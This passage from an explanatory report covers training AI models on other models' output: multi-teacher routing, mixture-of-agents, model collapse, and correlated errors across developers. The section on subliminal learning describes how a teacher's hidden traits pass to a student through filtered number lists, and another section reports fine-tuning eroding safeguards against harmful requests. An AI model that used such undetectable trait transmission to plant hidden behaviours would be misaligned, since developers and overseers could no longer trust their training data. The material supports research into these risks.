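GPT-4 then compared the students' responses to new prompts. The student trained on routed data beat the one taught only by Gemma 2, the best single teacher, in 49.3% of comparisons, lost in 38.5%, and tied in the rest. Assigning prompts to teachers at random again did worse than using one good teacher. The student trained that way won 42.8% of comparisons against one taught only by Llama 3 and lost 47.2%.

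The routing also reflected real differences between the teachers. The reward model chose Llama 3 for 60% of the English prompts and Aya 23 for 53% of the Arabic ones. It chose a Qwen model for about 31% of the Chinese prompts, but it chose a model specialised in Turkish for fewer than 1% of the Turkish ones. Routing's advantage over single teachers was larger in Turkish and Ukrainian, which have less training data, than in the other five languages. This is skill selection by language. It is also the best evidence in these experiments that models from separate developers can complement each other, because the companies had focused on different languages.

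There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The training sets were equally large, but the reward model chose from several answers per prompt, while each single teacher wrote only one. Odumakinde and colleagues didn't compare this with choosing the best of several answers from Gemma 2, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. They also tested two cheaper methods that need only one answer per prompt:

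- Sending each language to a specialist chosen in advance beat Gemma 2 by 47.9% to 42.2%. But Cohere had trained these specialists itself, partly on answers from a 104-billion-parameter model of its own, so much of this variety came from one company.
- Training a small model to predict which teacher would do best beat Gemma 2 by only 45.0% to 43.6%. This student also wrote much longer responses, about 243 tokens on average against 141, and automatic judges tend to favour length.

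On three tests with fixed answers, the differences nearly disappeared. The students averaged 59.3% with Gemma 2 as the teacher, 59.5% with the reward model's choices and 59.9% with the specialists chosen in advance.

It is also unclear whether any of the students surpassed their teachers. In a larger experiment, with about 1.36 million prompts in 23 languages, the student beat the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 by 50.1% to 43.2%. But the researchers didn't compare it with its teachers, which were much bigger models, including Mistral Large 2 and a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

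### Several models or several attempts

If the benefit comes partly from having many answers to choose from, a single model that gives many answers might do as well as a group. Experiments that combine models' answers at the time of use test this more directly than the training studies do. These experiments don't train a student model, but a developer could use the combined answers as training data, so the results show how good a teacher the group would make.

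*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) made the original case for mixing models. In its method, several open-weight models answer a question, and another model combines their answers. The paper reported that a group of open-weight models working this way could outperform GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, the test of general requests.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same six models and then replaced them with six answers from the strongest one, WizardLM-2. On its own, WizardLM-2 scored 53.1, and the other five scored between 25.4 and 43.9. The mixed group scored 59.1, which beat its best member, but six answers from WizardLM-2 scored 65.7.

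A Qwen model combined the answers in both cases, so this comparison isn't quite one model against several. WizardLM-2 may have benefited from having a different model combine its answers. When Li and colleagues used the same model to write and combine the answers, it still improved, though by less. One version of Gemma 2 rose from 76.7 to 78.5, and another from 72.4 to 75.0.

They also measured the trade-off between quality and variety in about 70 mixtures on each of three benchmarks. Quality was the models' average accuracy, and variety was the number of effectively different answers the group gave. Both helped, but quality mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with an improvement of 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for variety. At equal quality, then, a more varied group would be better, but adding models usually lowers the average quality.

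In one experiment, researchers combined 30 answers from a Qwen model to general-knowledge questions, then added a second model. Adding a Llama model of about the same ability raised accuracy by around two points. Adding a DeepSeek programming model, which was about five points weaker on these questions, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. These results are close to what the example with ten questions would predict. Still, the gain from adding Llama is weak evidence for mixing. In a separate test, three answers each from Qwen and Llama gave 70.7% accuracy, while six from Llama alone gave 71.3%.

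The mix narrowly beat the best single model when the questions covered several subjects. Li and colleagues averaged scores on benchmarks in general knowledge, programming and mathematics, with a different specialist model for each. The best mixture scored 60.0, compared with 59.7 for six answers from the programming model, which had the highest average of the three. Sending each question to the right specialist raised the score to 62.7, so, as with the languages, choosing the right model helped more than combining them all.

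These models are small and fairly old, and some differ greatly in quality. Today's leading developers have models of more similar quality, which should make mixing more attractive if the models' errors differ enough. But the six-sample comparison is still the right standard, because a developer can always take more samples from its own best model.

### Teachers that supply problems

Teachers can also contribute problems for a student to practise on, and Kim argues that this is the real value of having several. The argument follows an experiment in which the student that had failed to benefit from imitation was trained by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward for the share of tests its programs passed.

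The student solved four of 68 competition problems (5.9%) at the start, six (8.8%) at its peak and five (7.4%) at the end. Imitating the pooled solutions had lowered its score from four to two (2.9%). The change from a loss to a gain is interesting, but the gain was only one or two problems, and Kim acknowledges that differences of one problem are within the noise.

The reinforcement learning also had little to do with the variety of teachers, because it used public competition problems and their tests rather than any teacher's output. Kim didn't run a version with only one teacher. The experiment is more consistent with the view that one line of models is enough when a verifier is available than with the view that teachers must differ.

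### Breadth, safeguards and judging

Variety among teachers may be useful even if it doesn't raise a student's scores. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to the same set of general questions. The answers came from people, from a Llama model alone, or from four models, including Llama, by different developers.

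They used *perplexity* to measure how far each student had moved from its original way of writing. Perplexity is 1 if a model can predict every word of a text with certainty, and it rises as the text becomes harder for the model to predict. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama had a perplexity of 1.30 on its own responses, 1.26 on those of the student trained on Llama's answers, 1.38 on those of the mixed student (four sources), and 2.68 on those of the student trained on human answers. The Llama-only student had therefore become more predictable. The mixed student was better than the Llama-only student at predicting text that people had written.

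So four teachers prevented the narrowing that one caused, though they produced only about 6% of the increase that human data did. Four may not have been necessary. The single teacher came from the student's own family, so the student learned from text much like its own. A single teacher from another developer might also have prevented the narrowing, but Schaffelder and Gatt didn't test this.

Mixing teachers did not prevent the loss of safeguards. Training on either human or synthetic answers could make the models more willing to respond to harmful requests. Models trained on synthetic answers also kept more of their quality than those trained on human answers, which could make their harmful responses more useful to someone with bad intentions. The number of sources and the size of the source models both affected how well the models still resisted harmful requests.

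Mixing teachers helped more clearly with judging. Language models tend to rate their own text higher when they compare answers, which is a problem if a developer uses its models to assess each other. Training on human data reduced this bias most, followed by training on data from four sources, while data from Llama alone reduced it least. For tasks without a good verifier, where one company's models may rate their own mistakes as correct, reducing this bias could matter more than gaining a point or two on a mathematics test.

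## What happens when models train on AI output for many generations

Most of the experiments with several teachers trained each student only once. But a student can later teach the next model, and developers also collect AI-written text from the web, often without meaning to. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites an estimate that AI now writes up to 40% of the content on some popular sites, such as Quora. Over repeated rounds of training on AI output, small losses can add up. Variety among models could slow this decline, but that variety could also shrink with each generation.

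### Model collapse

A 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse. They fine-tuned each language model only on the previous model's output, according to *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, a 2024 article in Transformer. They discarded the original human text and didn't check the quality of the new text. Rare cases became less common in the data, errors built up, and the models eventually stopped being useful.

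A simple example shows how rare things disappear. Suppose one of 1,000 training documents mentions a certain rare disease. A perfect student learns that 0.1% of documents mention it, and then writes 1,000 documents to train the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$$

If a model's output doesn't mention the disease, the next model has no data on it to learn from or reproduce, so the loss is permanent. After ten generations, the chance that all mentions of the disease have disappeared is about 84%. Even if ten of the original documents had mentioned it, the chance would be about 18%.

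The student in this example has no bias against rare things. On average, the disease's share stays at one document in 1,000, but the actual share varies by chance, and if it reaches zero, the disease can't return. Real models can lose rare things faster. Low-temperature sampling helps a model avoid its sources' occasional mistakes, but it also leaves out rare truths. A model that always wrote the most probable document would drop the disease in the first generation.

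### Keeping real data and checking outputs

Critics of these experiments argue that developers keep their human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, let synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data instead of replacing it. Vu and colleagues count it among several studies in which accumulating data kept the error within a limit. In the example, the original document about the disease would stay in the training data, so a later model could learn what an earlier one had missed.

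The difference is easy to calculate for a model that only has to estimate an average. Suppose each generation produces a batch of data of the same size, and chance gives each batch's average an error with variance $\sigma^2$. If each batch replaces the last, every new error adds to the old ones in full, and the variance after $n$ generations is $n\sigma^2$. If the batches accumulate, batch $t$ is only $1/t$ of the pool, so its error shifts the estimate by only $1/t$ as much. The variance is then

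$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\sigma^2 \approx 1.64\,\sigma^2$$

After ten generations, the variance is 10 times the original if each generation's data replaces the last, but only 1.55 times the original if the data accumulates. Most of the experiments supporting this argument for accumulating data used small models, but Vu and colleagues cite a later paper that claims the same limit for all models.

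Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. According to Transformer, AI companies test the data automatically or have people filter it, and they use it mainly to fill gaps in human data. But checking catches wrong answers better than missing ones. A verifier can reject a false statement about the rare disease, but it can't add the disease back once the model has stopped mentioning it. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that training on checked answers made a model more accurate but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

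By 2026, there was little dispute that models collapse when they train only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this collapse inevitable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves it for a simple kind of distribution, and argues that adding even 1% real data changes the outcome.

Researchers disagree more about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), however, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

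These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people use "collapse" to mean different things. If a small part of the data contains a consistent error, collecting more data of the same kind reduces random error but not this one, so the model eventually stops improving. It doesn't get steadily worse, as it would if each generation's output replaced the earlier data. Accumulating data can therefore keep a model stable, but it doesn't let the model improve indefinitely. That is enough for a developer worried about polluted web data, but not for one that hopes to surpass its sources.

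### One model or sixteen

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) asked whether a group of models that learn from each other's output degrades less than one model that learns from its own. They used versions of Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 125 million parameters each. In each experiment, they made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of one of these models and divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among the copies.

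Each copy first trained on its own share of the text, then generated a 128-token continuation for every 128-token passage in that share. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations from all the copies, divided them equally again and trained the copies on them. They ran ten rounds in this way and, after each one, measured the copies' average perplexity on a fixed set of real Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means better prediction of that text.

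To find the best number of copies, Hodel and West averaged each group's perplexity over all the rounds so far. A single OPT model was best for up to three rounds, and a single GPT-2 model for up to two. Over ten rounds, four copies did best for both models. The groups of sixteen began with high perplexity, since each copy had seen only about 50,000 tokens of real text, but they improved while the single models deteriorated. When the researchers ran the OPT experiment for 20 rounds, the best number of copies kept rising.

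With a 350-million-parameter OPT model, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen. Sixteen was the largest number tested, so the true optimum may be higher. The larger model started out better than the smaller one but deteriorated more when it trained alone.

Replacing 10% of the AI-written text with real text in each round reduced perplexity, especially for the single model. This narrowed the gap between the groups but hardly changed the best number of copies. The critics propose a stronger remedy, in which a developer keeps all its original data and adds AI text each generation. If each addition were as large as the original dataset, half the data would be real after the first addition, and the real share would not fall to 10% until the ninth.

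Hodel and West explain their results by saying that the quality of training data depends on the model that learns from it. Let $p$ be the true distribution of text, $p_\theta$ the model's distribution and $\hat p_{\text{data}}$ the distribution of the training text. With $W_2$ as a measure of the distance between two distributions, they define

$$\delta = W_2(\hat p_{\text{data}}, p) - W_2(p_\theta, p)$$

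Training helps when $\delta$ is well below zero, meaning the training text is closer to the truth than the model is, and does harm when $\delta$ is well above zero. For example, text at a distance of 3 from the truth would improve a model at a distance of 5 but damage one at a distance of 2.

A model learns little from its own output because that output resembles what it has already learned, while another model's output may cover things that are new to it. Hodel and West give a second reason why larger groups do better: once the text has become harmful, each copy receives less of it.

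### How much of the benefit comes from variety

The second reason, which is unrelated to variety, is that each of the sixteen copies trains on only a sixteenth as much text per round as a single model does, so the groups differ in the amount of training as well as in the number of models. Hodel and West ran several tests to separate the two. Single models that trained on smaller amounts of their own output deteriorated about as much as before, and adding a second, identical model with the same data didn't prevent the decline.

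The study's best evidence that variety helps is that pairing OPT with GPT-2 worked consistently better than pairing two copies of either one, although all the models started with the same Wikipedia text. This was also the only comparison that involved models from separate developers, and the study included no pairing of two models that a single developer had deliberately made different. In the main experiment, all sixteen models were copies of the same one, so a single company could have run the whole group.

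Another of their tests makes the main result harder to interpret. When they trained an OPT model repeatedly on the same real text, its performance fell by an amount comparable to when it trained on its own output. Much of the decline may therefore have come from repeating the same material too often rather than from AI-written text as such. The group of sixteen partly avoided this problem because the researchers shuffled the text between rounds, so more than half of what each copy received in the tenth round came from Wikipedia passages it hadn't trained on before.

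Hodel and West also trained fresh OPT models on text from either the group of sixteen or the single model, and the two sets reached similar perplexities. This fits their explanation, since a fresh model doesn't have the particular gaps that exchange had filled for members of the group. But Clark's question is what a new model can gain from a varied set of teachers, and here the variety added little or nothing.

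The measure they used also limits what the experiment can show about superintelligence. Perplexity on the original text measures how well the models preserved what they learned from people. Hodel and West write that without human intervention, preservation is the best one can hope for. That is reasonable for this experiment, in which nothing checked the models' output, but AlphaZero improved far beyond its starting point because the rules of the game determined who won. The models were also tiny by today's standards. The experiment is some evidence that groups of models can retain human knowledge for longer, but it can't show whether they would surpass that knowledge.

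### Learning from each other's private data

Different developers may have different private data, and their models could pass some of it on through the text they write. In a paper first released in May 2025, Vu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of one base model on different subjects. In their main experiment, both models trained on text from books, which stood in for public data. One also trained on a private set of science questions, and the other on a private set of school mathematics problems.

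In each later round, the models trained on a mixture of their original data and new text from both models. The table shows the losses (lower is better) after eight rounds for the largest model tested, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

| Model and test | Start | No AI text | Half AI text | Only AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
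| Science model on mathematics | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

When half the training text was AI-generated, each model learned a good deal about the other's subject and stayed about as good at its own. The science model became nearly as good at mathematics as the specialist. When all of the text was AI-generated, the models still learned from each other, but the mathematics model got worse at mathematics. Experiments with three models and with smaller models gave broadly similar results.

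This is better evidence than Hodel and West's that exchange can teach a model something new, because the models kept using real data. However, the researchers prompted the models with questions from the private datasets, so the exchange may have passed on some human writing as well as what the models had learned from it. A single developer with both datasets could also have trained one model on them directly. In their theoretical analysis, Vu and colleagues treat access to everyone's real data as the ideal and measure how closely exchange approaches it, which implies that AI-written text is an imperfect substitute for sharing the data.

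The models also became more alike. In tests with a smaller Llama model, the researchers converted the two models' answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scored their similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. Over 15 rounds in which half the text was AI-generated, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. Without exchange, it fell to 0.70 and 0.79. On the book text, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even without exchange, so training on the same public data also made the models more alike.

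### Exchange reduces the variety it depends on

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a theory of how quickly this happens. In the theory, each model trains in every round on its own real data and on output from the models it is connected to. The parameter $\lambda$ is the weight on synthetic data relative to real data, so $\lambda = 1$ means equal amounts.

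Imagine two models whose real data have averages of 0 and 10. Each trains on half real data and half synthetic data, and the synthetic data come equally from both models. The first model settles where its average $a$ is halfway between its real data and the average of the two models, which by symmetry is 5:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5) = 2.5$$

The other model settles at 7.5. Exchange has reduced the gap between them from 10 to 5, and the variance from 25 to 6.25.

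For larger networks, Wei and colleagues measure diversity as the variance of the models' average outputs. If connections run equally in both directions, every model has the same $\lambda$, and each model reproduces the average of its training mixture exactly, then

$$\text{diversity of outputs} \le \frac{\text{diversity of real data}}{(1 + \lambda\mu_2)^2}$$

$\mu_2$ measures how well connected the network is. It equals 1 when every model draws equally on all the models, including itself, and is close to 0 when the network consists of groups that exchange little with each other. With $\lambda = 1$, diversity falls to at most 25% of its original level if $\mu_2 = 1$, and to at most about 83% if $\mu_2 = 0.1$.

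Wei and colleagues also trained four image generators, starting each with a different selection of pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One model had all ten categories, another had only cats and deer, and the other two had different animals and vehicles. Diversity generally fell faster when the models trained on more synthetic images and when the exchange between them was denser or stronger. Models that trained alone didn't lose diversity in this way, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability rather than useful differences. Image quality fell in every network as the share of synthetic data increased.

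Variety *between* models can fall because each model's own range has grown. If the model that could draw only cats and deer learns to draw ships, it becomes more capable and more like the others. The same thing happened when the science model learned mathematics. Models benefit from variety by learning from each other, but this leaves them less to learn from each other later.

If models never trained on each other's output, they would stay different but would not benefit from their differences. Hodel and West cite simulations of scientific communities in which success declines once scientists are so different that they stop learning from each other. The best amount of exchange is therefore somewhere between none and enough to erase the differences, and it depends on how quickly new differences appear.

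New differences between models can come from new real data, separate practice with a verifier, or new designs. In the theory of Wei and colleagues, some variety survives because each model keeps training on its own real data. If all the models had the same real data, they would have no lasting differences of this kind. None of the three studies includes models that keep improving by practising on checkable problems, so they can't show whether separate practice would create differences faster than exchange removes them. A single developer could also run separate practice by training specialists in different subjects.

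### Hidden traits in training data

AI-written text can also pass on traits that a human reader wouldn't notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove any response that contains anything except numbers, then train a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before the training.

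Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. The same parameters affect many of a model's outputs, so a change that makes the teacher favour cats may also slightly change which numbers it produces. If a student starts with the same parameters, learning to imitate those numbers tends to move it towards favouring cats too. In a model with different starting parameters, the same change in numbers may be unrelated to cats. The effect did not appear in their experiments on models with independent starting parameters, as expected under this explanation.

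More recently, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. The study used Pythia, a family of small language models whose versions differ in starting parameters, training data order or both. It compared students with control students whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every control, and the typical increase among those students.

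| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, a family of models with a different architecture. The effect was again weak, but statistically significant in every case. Random numbers that matched how often the teacher used each number passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo.

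Starting from the same model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Preferences then passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs with a shared starting model had no consistent advantage. Companies use a similar method to combine their own specialist models. Because the method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, traits are most likely to spread this way within one company or from open-weight models.

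Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. In their experiments with Qwen and Gemma models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect when training all the parameters of a small Pythia model. Their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

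Subliminal learning gives developers some reason to use teacher models unrelated to their own. A model trained on text from a closely related model may pick up quirks that a filter can't find and that a verifier, which checks only the answers, wouldn't reject. Text from an unrelated model seems to transmit these quirks less. But the subliminal learning experiments mostly tested preferences for favourite animals, with a few tests of trees, colours and bands. They don't show that a tendency to make particular mistakes in mathematics or science spreads in the same way.

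## How different the models of different developers are

Many developers have an advantage over one only if their models make different mistakes. Studies since 2025 have found that they often make the same ones. Models from separate developers seem to differ slightly more than models from a single developer, but one test of the newest models found no such gap.

### Measuring similarity

How often two models give the same answer is a poor measure of how different they are, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently are both right on 81% of questions. Agreement on right answers doesn't harm a student model trained on them, and only agreement on wrong answers removes the benefit of a vote among its teachers.

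In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. If a question has three wrong options, two models that choose among them at random will match a third of the time. But some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably match more often.

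Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy instead. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. Their similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

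Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 \approx 65\%$ of them. If these two agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, if the developer reveals it.

A simpler measure is the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. For tasks without a right answer, researchers such as Vu and colleagues score how similar the models' responses are in meaning.

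Researchers can also compare models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Kim and colleagues cite work that translated one model's representations into another's, and suggest that this similarity could help explain shared errors. But Goel and colleagues note that outsiders can't make this comparison for models whose parameters are secret, including most of the leading ones. Similar representations also don't guarantee the same mistakes.

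### The effective number of models

Correlated models give less information than their number suggests. If $n$ models' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $r$, then the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

With independent models, the variance would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The group is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

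independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as $5/3.4 \approx 1.5$. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so no number of such models counts as more than 1.7. In a practical case, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models classifying software were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, so it is only approximate for a group that mixes close relatives with very different models. It also describes the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the accuracy for an idealised case with two possible answers. Each model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and the models' scores have correlation $\rho$. If each model is right with probability $a$,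 then however many models vote, their error rate can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $a = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.6$, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.39, this is 25%. An unlimited number of such models would therefore vote correctly only 75% of the time. If their errors were independent, the vote would approach 100%.

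### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

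More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers. On HELM, if both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13.5 percentage points more often. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. This weakens the argument that rivals' models help, because the developers closest to superintelligence would gain the least from each other's models.

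Two studies from 2026 repeated these measurements on newer models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. A calculation that doesn't assume the same correlation between every pair of models gave 2.16.

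All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent models of the same ability would have reached about 94%. Groups of ten people counted as 5.8 by the same formula, but the comparison favors people because their majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared was not counted.

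*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of this skill, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to only 1.41 independent ones. The errors of five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.20, but those models were right only 66% of the time on average.

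The study also shows why a developer shouldn't choose models only for their low correlation. Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 and raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without the others because they made fewer errors, even though they shared a larger proportion of them.

Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though not on the same questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

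When models share errors, a majority vote can also miss right answers that some of them give. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A developer that could recognise the right answers could therefore get more of them from the group than from the best model, but one that relied on the majority would do better using the best model alone.

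### One developer's models against several developers'

It is natural to assume that models from one developer are more alike than models from different developers. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper about models that interpret images, builds this assumption into a proof that each family of models should get a single vote. Most of the measurements support it, but the differences are small:

| Study and test | Measure | Same developer | Different developers |
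|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both err | 46% | 40% |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Same wrong answer when both err | 62% | 60% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | Error correlation | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The percentages are estimates for AI models of average accuracy. They come from a statistical model that also accounts for other similarities. Kohli's RewardBench figures follow from the average correlation and the reported difference between the two kinds of pair.

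These comparisons rest on few models. Kohli had only two pairs from the same developer, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues' same-developer figure comes from three Gemini models. On a second dataset, about safety, the correlation was 0.32 among those three and 0.60 among GPT, Claude and Grok.

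Even if the difference in Kohli's first test is real, it would make a vote only slightly more accurate. In the idealised case above, where each model is right 70% of the time, lowering the error correlation from 0.44 to 0.39 raises a vote's maximum accuracy from about 74% to 75%.

Models that share a starting point are much more alike. On HELM, two Llama models, one built on the language-only version of the other's family, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to how often two models matched, beyond the effect of sharing a developer. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen model that differed only in their random seed. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

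Sampling one model repeatedly adds even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. By the formula, any number of answers from one model would count as at most 1.1 independent answers, while answers from any number of different models would count as at most 1.7. But models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other models, so adding a second model from the same family would have helped about as much as adding one from another developer.

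A developer therefore probably can't match the variety among its rivals' models with repeated samples or lightly trained copies, but it may come close with models it trains more separately. The same-developer pairs in these studies were ordinary products, and nobody had tried to make their errors differ. Step 3 of the argument requires rivals' models to differ more than a developer's own models would if it tried to make their errors differ, and these results make that doubtful.

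### Similarity in open-ended answers

Many requests have no right answer, and for these a student model might need a range of ideas more than a vote on which answer is correct. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. It tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair, where 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies and countries, scored 0.81. Repeated responses from one model were usually a little more alike, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

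These numbers are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for randomly paired responses, but random pairs mostly answer different requests, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

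Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river. People have used this metaphor since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Neither study compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of responses from people online but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

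*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) did compare models with people, using standard creativity tests. Responses from a group of different models varied much less than responses from a group of people, even after the study adjusted for similarities between models and for differences in how people and models structure their answers. This is better evidence that models from different developers vary less than people do, though only for the kinds of creativity those tests measure.

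Asking models to be original makes their responses more diverse in only some respects. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, which made the responses more varied by several measures but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from several companies still tended to propose similar digital and technological solutions.

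Models that give similar answers to open-ended requests don't necessarily make similar mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to such requests with their errors on ten benchmarks. It scored how much more often each pair of models made the same mistake than expected from their error rates and from how often other models chose each wrong answer. The score was almost the same for the pairs whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning (0.141) and the pairs whose answers were furthest apart (0.139).

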